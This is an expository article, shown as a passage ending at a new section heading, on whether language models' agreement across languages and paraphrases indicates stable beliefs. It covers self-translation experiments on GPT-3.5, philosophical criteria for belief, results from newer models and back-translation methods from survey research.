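# Cross-lingual consistency of language model answers as a test of stable beliefs

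## What the test is and what counts as a belief

Cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions that a language model answers the same way in two or more languages, whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers measure it by asking a model the same question in each language and comparing the answers. Some treat a high score as a sign that the model holds beliefs that do not depend on how a question is worded.

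A model that must answer yes or no to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and its German version, "Ist Canberra die Hauptstadt Australiens?", can give four possible pairs of answers. "Yes" and "ja" are both right, and "no" and "nein" are both wrong, but the answers agree in either case. The other two pairs, "yes" with "nein" and "no" with "ja", are disagreements. Since the question has one correct answer, exactly one reply in each of these pairs is wrong. A researcher can see this without an answer key, which is part of the test's appeal.

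### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its probabilities come close to how that text continues. They then train chat models further, for instance by having people rate answers and using the ratings to steer the model towards helpful or truthful replies.

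To produce an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It usually picks at random, according to the model's probabilities for the next token, so the same model can answer "yes" to a question one time and "no" the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. OpenAI and Google use a scale from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, according to *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026). At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which should make the answers identical, but online services can still return different answers to the same input, as the AI company Thinking Machines pointed out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

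The training text also differs between languages in amount and content. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so researchers estimate the amounts from the web. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and German for 5.9%. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used a 2023 web crawl with similar proportions (46% English, 5.8% German, 0.7% Swedish) and assumed that the training data of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they studied, followed the same order. Most German text on the web is not a translation of the English text, and it has its own topics and gaps.

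### Accuracy, consistency and stability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency across languages is the agreement between a model's answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not those answers are correct. Stability is the agreement between a model's answers when the identical question is repeated in one language, and this figure is the same-question baseline. The table shows invented answers to the Canberra question for four models, with two runs in each language.

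| Model | English, two runs | German, two runs | Accurate? | Consistent across languages? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes | ja, ja | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no, no | nein, nein | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes, yes | nein, nein | in English only | no | yes |
| D | yes, no | nein, ja | half the time | depends on which runs one compares | no |

Model B's answers are consistent across languages but wrong, which people new to the test find odd. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Marrakesh" when the correct answer is Rabat, and "Marrakesch" when asked the same question in German.

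The test needs a baseline because of models like D. If a researcher asks the question once in each language, both C and D answer "yes" in English and "nein" in German. The researcher has to repeat the question in each language to find that model C's answers depend on the language, while model D's vary even within one language.

When answers are longer than a word, researchers have to decide when two replies count as the same. Dalla Pria and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, adapted from Reddit discussions, 30 times each, and then again in five framings that prescribed a style of reasoning. They used a separate program to turn each reply into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Both models averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

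That is high, but it is hard to convert into a rate of agreement. The underlying measure runs from −1 to 1, so a reported 0.93 was 0.86 before rescaling. Two long replies can also share a topic and most of their vocabulary while differing on the yes-or-no point. GPT-5 even scored higher across framings than across identical repeats, probably because the authors compared averages of 30 replies for the framings, and averaging removes much of the random variation.

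### The bilingual colleague and Frege's distinction

Someone fluent in French and English should give the same answer about whether a statement is true in either language. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) built their test in *Separating form and meaning* on this expectation. The reasoning is that her answer depends on what she thinks the world is like, and the world stays the same when the language changes. If a model's answers rest on a comparable picture of the world, they should also stay the same across languages.

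The vocabulary for this test comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 discussed a puzzle about names. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus. Astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, but "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial. Frege concluded that the meaning of a name must include more than the thing it names. He therefore separated an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. Someone who doesn't know that the two stars are the same planet can believe that the evening star is visible tonight and deny that the morning star is, without contradicting herself.

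Ohmer and colleagues borrow Frege's distinction between sense and reference. They treat a question and its translation as two senses with one reference, and call agreement between the answers multisense consistency. In 2024 they conceded that they use Frege's terms loosely, because on his view two expressions can also share a sense. A good translation of a plain factual question plausibly shares the sense of the original, since the German "Hauptstadt" presents a city in much the same way as "capital".

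The looseness matters when the answers disagree. Frege's theory allows a reasonable person to answer differently if she does not know that two expressions refer to the same thing, and Saul Kripke later based a famous puzzle on a bilingual speaker in roughly this position. Conflicting answers therefore count against a model only if it can, in some usable way, recognise the two questions as equivalent. Ohmer and her co-authors try to ensure this by having the tested model write the translation.

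### A behavioural criterion of belief

As a working definition, a belief is a state that makes a model treat a claim as true across wordings, languages and tasks. The test is meant to determine whether models have such states. Comparing answers doesn't reveal a model's internal states, so the test uses a behavioural criterion, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim and its equivalents when asked.

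Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, adopt this criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues for it in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as what they would say, do, infer and feel, and not on the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone is an extravert if they are disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like.

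He holds that belief includes conscious experience, and it is disputed whether any AI system could have that. He therefore writes "belief*" for the pattern of behaviour without the experience. His conditions for belief* include consistently affirming the claim when asked directly, using it in inference and rarely denying it.

Schwitzgebel's wording covers translation, though he does not discuss it. His criterion allows for text "of similar content", and a German translation of an English sentence surely has similar content. Using the criterion this way requires competence in both languages. An English speaker with no German cannot answer "Ist Canberra die Hauptstadt Australiens?", but that does not show that she has no view about Canberra. Ohmer and colleagues left out languages with less web text than Swedish for a related reason, since the model's answers are informative only if it can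 translate the questions accurately.

How much a model believes* will then vary with the subject. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then a few lines later gave the correct answer, cobalt. He found the models of that time very consistent on whether Paris is the capital of France. He expects no sharp line between the two kinds of case and recommends attributing belief* wherever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

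Ward and colleagues, who use the criterion themselves, caution that answers to questions give a narrow view of what a model believes, and that consistency in that setting may not carry over to others. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection, that something can carry information without knowing anything. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow has any knowledge. On their account, a state is a belief because truth is its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false.

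When a model is trained on text alone, its internal states are good or bad according to how well they predict the text, not whether they are true. Where the text is mistaken, the best prediction may be the mistake. Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can change this and turn some of those states into beliefs.

If they are right, agreement between languages cannot by itself settle whether a model has beliefs. An encyclopedia with matching English and German editions would give the same answers in both languages, yet it has no beliefs. A superficialist could reply that the encyclopedia draws no conclusions from its contents and does not revise them when new evidence arrives. But that reply relies on conditions for belief other than consistent answers to direct questions.

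### From paraphrases to translations

Researchers tested models on different English wordings before they tested them in different languages. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues collected fill-in-the-blank sentences in several English wordings and counted how often a model gave the same answer across them. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues adopted this measure explicitly as evidence about belief.

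Their models were tiny by present standards, with about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and could not chat. The researchers trained five copies further on each dataset, with different random starting points, and then measured the share of paraphrase pairs that produced the same output. The zsRE dataset consists of questions built from Wikipedia, such as which team the player Ali Kanaan plays for, reworded as which team he is associated with. Paraphrase consistency on zsRE was 69.5%. On the other dataset, Wikidata5m, the model has to complete a statement such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", paraphrased as "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to". Consistency there was 25.8%.

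The dataset partly explains the low figure. The rewording changes the person's name as well as the relation, so a model that does not connect Mary Good with Mary Lowe Good is like the stargazer who has not heard about Venus. She also received more than one award, and the measure as defined would count two different correct answers as a mismatch.

Consistency was higher when the model answered the original wording correctly (91.8% against 61.4% on zsRE, and 37.2% against 24.6% on Wikidata5m). One would expect such a gap if many of the wrong answers were guesses.

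Hase and colleagues also tested simple inferences. When models correctly labeled a claim like "a viper is a vertebrate" as true, they also correctly labeled what follows from it, that a viper has a brain, 85.6% of the time. But when models labeled the conclusion false, they labeled the original claim false only 16.5% of the time.

The paper treats all this as limited evidence of belief. It grants that one could reasonably set a stricter standard, but keeps the word "belief" because it holds that answers can be beliefs to varying degrees. The properties that philosophers list, such as logical consistency and sensitivity to new information, also come in degrees, and a strict threshold would rule out much of what people sincerely assert. On this view, a consistency score indicates how belief-like an answer is, and there is no particular percentage at which the answer becomes a belief.

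Larger models still answer inconsistently when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts and mathematics, the strongest of them GPT-4.1 and the larger versions of Qwen 3. They filtered the paraphrases to keep the meaning the same and removed random sampling as far as the settings allowed. Average accuracy barely changed with the wording, because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly in the original wording and 37.4% across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of those questions, its answers received conflicting grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) depending on the wording.

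The smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest rate of conflict in the study, 47.6% on school mathematics, compared with 16.5% for the largest Qwen 3 model on the same problems. More parameters and explicit step-by-step reasoning both made answers more consistent but did not eliminate conflict. Some of the conflict in the GPT models may be the run-to-run variation that Thinking Machines describes, because those models were accessed through an online service.

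Translating a question usually changes more of its wording than paraphrasing it does. A paraphrase usually keeps the names and many of the other words; Faghih and colleagues discarded a rewording only when it shared at least 80% of its words with the original. A model can therefore give matching answers to paraphrases because it responds to the same key words. In the German version of the Canberra question, only the word "Canberra" stays the same, so matching answers are less likely to be due to shared wording, provided the two questions mean the same thing.

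## Asking a question, translating it and asking again

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes try to ensure that two questions mean the same thing by having the model under test do the translation, a step called self-translation here. They tested two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Later models have long surpassed both, so the scores below are out of date, but the design is still the most thorough of its kind.

### The procedure

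The experiment has four steps.

1. Ask the model every source question and record the answers r.
2. Have the same model translate every question, with a plain request such as "Please translate the following text into German".
3. Ask the model the translated questions and record the answers r*.
4. Compare the answers pair by pair and compute C = (1/n) Σ f(r, r*).

Here n is the number of questions, and f is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Cross-lingual consistency, C, is therefore the share of questions whose two answers match.

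In the paraphrase detection task, the model reads two sentences and answers yes or no to whether they mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence describes the river Tabaci as a tributary of the Leurda, and the second describes the Leurda as a tributary of the Tabaci. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "no" in English. It then translated the pair correctly into German and answered "ja", so f is 0 for this pair.

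Comparing answers to yes-or-no questions only requires treating "yes" and "ja" as the same answer. Questions about facts need more preparation, because a city or an athlete can have several names. Ohmer and colleagues drew up sets of equivalent names, such as Berlin, Berlijn and Berlino. Two answers count as the same if they belong to the same set or, when neither belongs to any set, if they are spelled identically.

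The main reason to have the model translate the question itself is that it might otherwise give different answers because it doesn't recognize that the two versions mean the same thing, like a stargazer who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. When the model translates the English question into German, it treats the two as equivalent, and a human translator's choices cannot cause a disagreement. Researchers also need no test set in the second language, and the translations are new each time, so they cannot already be in the model's training data.

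A model may be able to translate a question without connecting the two versions when it answers. In the 2023 study, Ohmer and colleagues sent each input as a separate request, so the model had no record of having written the German sentence, whereas a bilingual person would usually remember. The procedure tests whether a model that can translate a question on request also treats the two versions as equivalent when it answers them.

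### Agreement on facts and on language tasks

The 2023 study used English, German and Chinese. It tested paraphrase detection and natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When GPT-3.5 translated the English tasks into German and answered them, its answers matched its English answers on 84% of the paraphrase questions and 74% of the inference questions. For Chinese, agreement was 76% and 67%. When the model answered the identical English questions twice, agreement was 99% and 98%, so random sampling explains very little of the disagreement between languages. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, agreement with English was 89% for German and 81% for Chinese.

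In 2024, the same authors used a newer version of GPT-3.5 and replaced Chinese with Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They also had the model reword the English questions, to compare rewording with translation. The factual questions came from templates such as "In what year was the writer [name] born?" The model translated only the template, except in the sums, where it also translated the numbers. Native speakers could therefore check every template by hand.

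The four language tasks were paraphrase detection, inference, commonsense choice (which of two statements fits better with a given one) and reading comprehension. The model could not produce usable rewordings for reading comprehension. It sometimes left out the passage or answered the question instead of rewording it.

The table gives English accuracy, then agreement with the first English run, in percent. The figures are from Ohmer and colleagues.

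| Task | English accuracy | Same question again | Reworded English | German | Italian | Dutch | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number from position in the periodic table | 37.8 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 70.0 |
| Olympic medallists, 100 metres | 55.4 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Olympic medallists, downhill skiing | 37.6 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 64.1 | 59.8 |
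| Writers' years of birth | 76.2 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Company headquarters | 78.2 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| Paraphrase detection | 75.6 | 95.2 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Inference | 43.7 | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| Commonsense choice | 84.4 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 85.9 | 97.1 | – | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 83.3 |

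The table leaves out sums and atomic numbers looked up by chemical symbol. The model got nearly all of these right in English, so its agreement with English would be almost the same as its accuracy in the other language.

Agreement is below the baseline in every row and every language. The difference is especially large for the downhill questions. When the authors repeated the 117 English questions unchanged, 104 answers stayed the same (88.9%), but only 72 did (61.5%) when the model reworded the questions in English. Most of the changed answers named another skier, often one who had won a different medal in the same race.

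Ohmer and colleagues take the high baseline as evidence that the model was not choosing among many equally likely names, because it would then seldom have given the same wrong name twice. That is right for names with equal probabilities, but the team had set the temperature to 0.2, which magnifies small preferences. If a single token decides between two names, and one is twice as probable as the other at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature 0.2 is 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The model can then repeat an answer almost every time despite a mild preference, and a slight change of wording could reverse that preference.

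The scoring also counted some matching answers as disagreements. Two of the first ten disagreements listed between English and Swedish on the 100 metres are "Francis Lane" against "Frank Lane" and "Valeriy Borzov" against "Valeri Borzov". In the company questions, "Dublin" did not match "Dublino". Factual agreement was therefore somewhat higher than the table shows. The baseline also understated agreement, because "Didier Défago" did not match "Didier Defago".

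The authors say that translation tends to change more answers than rewording does. On the five sets of factual questions in the table, however, the plain average is almost the same for reworded English (79.1%) and German (79.8%), and it is between 75% and 77% for the other three languages. Much of the apparent effect of language may therefore be an effect of wording in general, at least for languages as close to English as these.

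Inference has the lowest score in the table, 51.2% for German, while commonsense choice stayed above 84% in every version. But the model also did poorly on inference in English, with 43.7% accuracy where guessing would give about 33%. In 2023 an earlier version of GPT-3.5, given a differently worded instruction, reached 71% accuracy in English and 74% agreement with German. Swedish, which has the least web text of the five languages, had the highest agreement on this task, at 82.8%. So the low German score is probably due more to the instruction and model version than to how well the model knew German.

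### Whether translation errors explain the disagreement

A weakness of self-translation is that the model's answers can differ just because it translated the question badly. Ohmer and colleagues examined this problem in several ways.

Native speakers of each language judged the translated templates and instructions largely correct, though the wording often followed the English more closely than a native speaker's would. They found small mistakes, such as a grammatical slip in Swedish and an unsuitable Italian word for "premise". The authors compared the translated task sentences with existing human translations, using standard automatic measures, and found high quality throughout. Translation quality hardly predicted whether an answer would change, with correlations in 2024 ranging from −0.06 to 0.21. When the authors kept only the best translations, agreement changed by between −2.7 and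 +2.0 percentage points.

The rewordings are more doubtful. The English inference instruction asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis. GPT-3.5 reworded this as a request to determine whether the two "are related" and to answer "entailment" if the premise "supports" the hypothesis. A premise can support a hypothesis without entailing it. Wet streets support the claim that it has rained, but someone may have washed them. The 56.3% agreement on reworded inference questions is therefore partly agreement between answers to two different tasks.

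Addition is the clearest case of the model translating a question well but answering it badly. The numbers were written as words ("three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three"), and the model had to reply in digits. It translated 99.6% of the number pairs correctly into German but solved only 45.2% of the German sums, compared with 99.4% of the English ones. In Swedish, it translated 81.0% of the pairs correctly and solved 19.2% of the sums. The authors suggest that spelled-out numbers are rare in the training text, which would lower accuracy most in languages with less text overall.

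Ohmer and colleagues also replaced the model's translations of the task sentences with human ones, while keeping the model's translation of the instruction. If the model's translations had been the main problem, agreement should have risen, but it fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points, and rose by 0.7 points in the other. The researchers conclude that the model treats its own translations as slightly closer in meaning to the source than the human ones. The native speakers had noticed that the model's translations of the instructions stay close to the English wording. If its translations of the task sentences do too, they may preserve more of the cues that produced the English answer, which would be a simpler explanation. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

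For the 2023 study, Ohmer and colleagues checked by hand all 329 paraphrase questions on which English and German disagreed, and the first half of the changed inference questions, 664 in all. They looked for other explanations for the changed answers, such as an ambiguous sentence or a poor translation. One English sentence began with "film stars", which could mean famous actors or that a film has certain people in its cast. They counted a case as explained even when it was unclear whether the ambiguity had affected the answer. They still found no alternative explanation for 78% of the changed paraphrase answers and 86% of the changed inference answers.

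One of their favourite cases is less convincing than they suggest. Its first sentence lists famous jazz clubs in Culver City and Hollywood, and its second denies that Los Angeles has any. GPT-3.5 called this a contradiction in English but an entailment in German. The authors suspect that German text mentions less often that Culver City is part of Los Angeles, and they call the case powerful evidence. But the first sentence also mentions Hollywood, which is enough to establish the contradiction. GPT-3.5 also chose "entailment" for 62% of all the German questions and 48% of the English ones, although it was the correct answer for only 33%. Its German answer here may just reflect that preference.

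### Translating only the instruction or only the data

Each question in these tasks has an instruction, which explains what to do, and data, which are the sentences to judge. A person could fail in German because she misunderstands the instruction, or because she understands it but not the sentences. To find out which happens with a model, Ohmer and colleagues translated one part at a time and left the other in English. The table shows their 2024 results for German as percent agreement with the all-English version.

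| Task | Only instruction in German | Only data in German | Both in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 77.8 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Inference | 57.9 | 88.5 | 51.2 |
| Commonsense choice | 94.0 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 94.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

In the inference task, most of the disagreement comes from translating the instruction. Agreement is 88.5% with English instructions and German sentences but 57.9% with German instructions and English sentences, against a same-question baseline of 96.0%. The instruction is long and asks for one of three technical labels ("Implikation", "Widerspruch" or "neutral"). The sentences matter more in commonsense choice and reading comprehension, which have simple instructions.

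The 2023 study supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 answered 48% of the inference questions correctly when the instruction and the sentences were both in German. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first translated both into English, to 64% when it translated only the instruction, and to 49% when it translated only the sentences. In the occasional answers where the model explained itself, it seemed to misunderstand the German instruction, as if any direct connection between two sentences counted as entailment.

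If a model misreads a German request, its answer is weak evidence of what it believes. The 51.2% score for German inference therefore overstates how much the model's judgement of the sentences depends on their language. The 88.5% score is a better measure, and it is still 7.5 points below the baseline. The factual questions can't be checked this way because they have no separate data to translate.

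### Right answers, wrong answers and home languages

The authors also compared agreement on questions the model answered correctly in the source language with agreement on those it got wrong. In the 2023 study, 89% of the correct English paraphrase judgements stayed the same in German, but only 67% of the incorrect ones did. For inference questions translated from German into English, the figures were 83% and 45%. When the authors repeated the questions in English, even the wrong answers recurred 98% of the time on paraphrases and 96% on inference. The 2024 study also found higher agreement for correct answers on all its tasks.

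Ohmer and colleagues reason that a model can learn the same correct answer separately from English and German text, but is less likely to learn the same mistake twice by accident. Matching correct answers therefore need not have a common source. If they did, mistakes should match across languages about as reliably as correct answers do. Mistakes match less reliably, so Ohmer and colleagues infer that the model learned at least some of the correct answers separately in each language.

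On a yes-or-no task, however, a shared mistake can also come from response bias. Only 45% of the sentence pairs were real paraphrases, but the model answered yes to 58% of them in English, 62% in its own German translation and 69% in its own Chinese translation. A model biased towards yes in both languages will make the same mistake on many pairs without interpreting them consistently. Of the answers that changed between English and German, 60% went from no to yes, as did 72% of those that changed between English and Chinese. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from a tendency to answer yes that varies with the language, rather than from inconsistent judgements about particular sentences.

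The last and most direct follow-up tested whether GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the language matched the subject's country. The writers and companies came in equal numbers from the United States, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Accuracy was higher in the matching language in every case except that of the Italian writers, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). On Dutch writers, for instance, accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 points above the average for all five languages. GPT-3.5 thus produced some facts more easily in the language in which people presumably write about them most. The effect is small, though, and many of the disagreements in the table must have other causes.

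### What the authors concluded and what they left open

In both papers, Ohmer and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's understanding of a task depends on the form in which the task is presented. They contrast this with people. Studies suggest that bilinguals store the words of their two languages separately but the meanings together. Children also accept two names for the same object more readily if the names come from different languages. Changing the language of a question should therefore affect a person's answer no more than rewording it in the same language does.

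The authors wrote in 2024 that their test mainly provides "negative evidence". Disagreement between languages counts against an understanding shared across them, but even perfect agreement would not establish one, since a model might have mastered each language separately. They also point out that the test measures little once a model answers everything correctly.

The baseline for how often the model disagrees with itself on the same question comes from English only. If its German answers vary more from run to run than its English ones, random sampling explains more of the disagreement between languages than the baseline suggests. Repeating the German questions would have shown whether they do.

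Another difficulty is that the model had to reply with a single name, number or label, which left it no natural way to say that it didn't know. When the authors removed this restriction, the model rarely answered that it didn't know, except about writers, and there it did so inconsistently between English and German. A forced guess about an obscure writer's year of birth can change with the language even if no belief changes, because the model may have had none.

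The choice of languages also limits the result. English, German, Dutch and Swedish are closely related, and Italian shares much of its scholarly vocabulary with English. The 2023 study found that translating from English gave lower agreement for Chinese than for German, but it covered no factual questions.

### Results from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the whole procedure on a model from 2025 or 2026. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*. They had a November 2024 version of GPT-4o translate a well-known 30-question physics test into 53 languages and then take the test in each one. They wanted to know whether such translations are good enough for teaching, so they reported accuracy instead of agreement.

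Their figures can still be converted into a rate of agreement with English. The model correctly answered all 19 questions that did not require a picture in five English runs, so any wrong answer to these questions in another language disagrees with the English one. Of 1,007 answers in other languages, 18 were wrong, so the agreement is 98.2%.

At least five of the 18 came from mistranslation rather than from how the model answered. The Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu translations changed "arithmetic sum" to "vector sum" in the answer options, and the Somali translation changed "opposing" to "perpendicular". Babayeva and colleagues found that the model correctly answered each question as translated. Mistranslation therefore explained a good share of the few disagreements here, but only a small part of GPT-3.5's. The high score has the limitation that Ohmer and colleagues described, since agreement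 and accuracy are the same thing on questions this easy for the model.

The same conversion works for one set of results from late-2025 models. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 43 languages on 25 reading and mathematics questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. With reasoning effort set to high, Opus 4.5 answered every English question correctly in all five runs. Its agreement with English therefore equals its accuracy in the other languages, which averaged about 96.5% and ranged from 88.0% in Greek to 100% in six languages, including Swedish and Georgian.

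These figures are for official human translations. Sapenov and Savelka also tested the questions in Google Translate versions, and accuracy was no lower. Opus 4.5 scored 97.4% with Google Translate and 96.6% with the human translations, and GPT-5.1 scored 96.1% and 95.7%. For strong models and simple questions, the choice of translator seems to matter little, although neither model translated its own questions here.

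On harder questions, newer models still give different answers in different languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compares four models, including xAI's Grok 4, on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering. Average accuracy was nearly the same in Persian and English, but the models chose the same option in both languages for only 74.8% to 83.4% of the questions. They answered 13.6% to 19.6% correctly in only one language. The gains and losses cancelled out, much as they did for English rewordings in the work of Faghih and colleagues.

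Translation errors are an unlikely explanation. A faulty translation should push several models in the same direction, and only 5 of the 433 questions showed such a shift for three or more of the four models. However, the models did not each translate the questions themselves, as they would in self-translation. All four answered the same two versions, so at most one could have written the translations.

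Models' judgements about other texts also change with the language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests models that decide which of two answers to a question is better, a job developers often give to models instead of human raters. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the decisions changed when the material was no longer all in English. GPT-4.1 Mini was the most sensitive to Chinese, and the changes usually affected whether the decision was correct.

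*MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, builds directly on the work of Ohmer and colleagues. Even for the best models tested, the questions a model answered correctly in one language overlapped by less than 50% with those it answered correctly in another. This figure is not comparable with C because it excludes matching wrong answers. The researchers had no practical way to tell whether two wrong answers in different languages meant the same thing.

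No study has yet combined hard questions with self-translation and repeated each question in both languages. Such a study would also need to reword the questions in English, because Faghih and colleagues found that answers often change with the wording alone. A disagreement between English and Persian may therefore come mostly from the wording rather than the language.

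## Round-trip translation and other checks that two questions mean the same

When the researcher rather than the model supplies the translation, the test depends on the accuracy of a text the researcher often cannot read. The usual remedy is round-trip translation, or translating a text into another language and back. Researchers use this name for three procedures that test different things.

### Three procedures that share a name

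In a back-translation check, one translator puts the English question into German, and a second translates the German back into English without having seen the original. The researcher compares the two English texts and treats any difference in meaning as a possible error in the German. The check doesn't require any answers from the model under test. A researcher who reads no German can use it to find a dropped "not" or a wrong number, but it gives little idea of how natural the German sounds, and it misses errors that the second translator corrects.

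In round-trip rewording, the researcher translates an English question into another language, such as German, and back, then asks the model the new English version. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" might come back as "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" If the answer changes even though the meaning survived both translations, the model is sensitive to wording in English. This does not measure cross-lingual consistency, because the model never receives the question in German.

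Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, used round-trip translation to reword test texts for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. A version of Google's Gemma 3 translated each text into a random language and back, and three people rated how well 100 of the English results kept their meaning. The average was 4.10 out of 5, about the same as for direct paraphrases (4.07). For Spanish originals it was 3.63, and the raters agreed less. The English ratings had a standard deviation of 1.16, so some texts must have lost a good deal of their meaning. In addition, 5.51% of the texts came back unchanged, and asking them again would only repeat the original question.

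In answer translation, the researcher asks the German question, translates the reply into English and compares it with the reply to the English question. One person or program can then judge answers from many languages. The procedure cannot reveal a mistake in the German question, because only the answer is translated back into English, and translating the answer can introduce another mistake. For example, an English speaker who knows that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia will answer "no" to "Is Sydney not the capital of Australia?", while a Japanese speaker who knows the same can answer "hai", agreeing with the negative statement. A program that translates "hai" as "yes" will wrongly record a disagreement.

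### Brislin's back-translation of questionnaires

The back-translation check comes from survey research, where psychologists needed the same questionnaire in several languages. Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970) made it widely known, though others had used it before. For a survey in Laos published in 1963, a researcher named Fink could not find anyone to translate between English and Lao, so the questions went through Thai in both directions.

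Brislin studied 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam who together spoke ten languages besides English. The students translated short essays into their own languages or back into English. Raters then compared the original English with the back-translated English and listed every error that might change the meaning. Bilingual raters also compared some of the Chamorro and Palauan versions directly with the English to see whether these errors reflected faults in the translations themselves. Coulthard (2013) gives the figures in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*.

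The two error counts had a correlation of 0.58, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Errors in the returned English were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with how well bilingual readers answered questions about the translated essay, although Brislin suspected that those questions were too easy to separate good translations from bad ones.

He had expected the check to miss some errors, and named three ways a faulty translation can come back as perfect English. Both translators may treat two words as equivalent when they don't quite match, such as "friend" and "amigo". The back-translator may be skilled enough to make sense of a poor translation. Or the translation may keep English grammar, which makes it easy to turn back into English but hard to read for people who know only the target language.

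Mismatched words can change the right answer to a question without back-translation revealing it. Palauan, for example, has a single word for blue and green. If a translator uses that word in the question "Is grass blue?", the back-translator may turn it into "blue" again. The English then matches the original, but the right answer has changed from no to yes because the Palauan word also covers green. A careful translator can avoid this. In another of Brislin's tests, students assembled a picture from blue and green paper. Palauan speakers averaged 0.2 errors out of a possible eight with Palauan instructions and 0.4 with English ones, so the translators had evidently found a way to distinguish the colours.

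Brislin was also willing to change the English when it would not translate well, a practice known as decentering. To make the English easier to translate, he kept sentences simple, repeated nouns instead of using pronouns, and avoided metaphors, the passive voice and hypothetical phrasings. These rules still make sense for anyone drafting test questions. Six translators needed three rounds and more than 200 hours to produce a Chamorro version of a 33-item true-or-false questionnaire.

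He then gave the questionnaire to 80 bilingual students, randomly divided into four groups. One group answered in English, one in Chamorro, and two answered alternate items in each language. The groups' average number of "true" answers ranged only from 13.95 to 14.45. Across items, the number of students who answered "true" in English correlated at 0.89 with the number who did so in Chamorro.

Because Brislin assigned people to groups at random, he could assume that the groups had similar opinions and take matching answers as evidence of a good translation. Researchers who test a language model's beliefs instead assume that the translation is good and take matching answers as evidence about the model. The same answers cannot establish both, because a mismatch may come from the question or from whoever answers it. These researchers therefore need separate evidence that the questions are equivalent.

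Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in Translation*, point out that people who answer the same question in two languages may suspect that the versions differ and look for a new interpretation the second time. A model doesn't have this problem if it receives the two versions in separate requests, because it can't compare them.

Back-translation became the standard check in survey research despite these problems. Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, cites a review of 47 nursing studies on translated questionnaires and tests, 38 of which used back-translation. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg compare the method to a primitive metal detector, which misses a lot and cannot identify what it does pick up. Someone who reads both languages still has to find and correct the fault, and Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg think that person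 would do better to compare the original and the translation directly.

### How the right answer can flip

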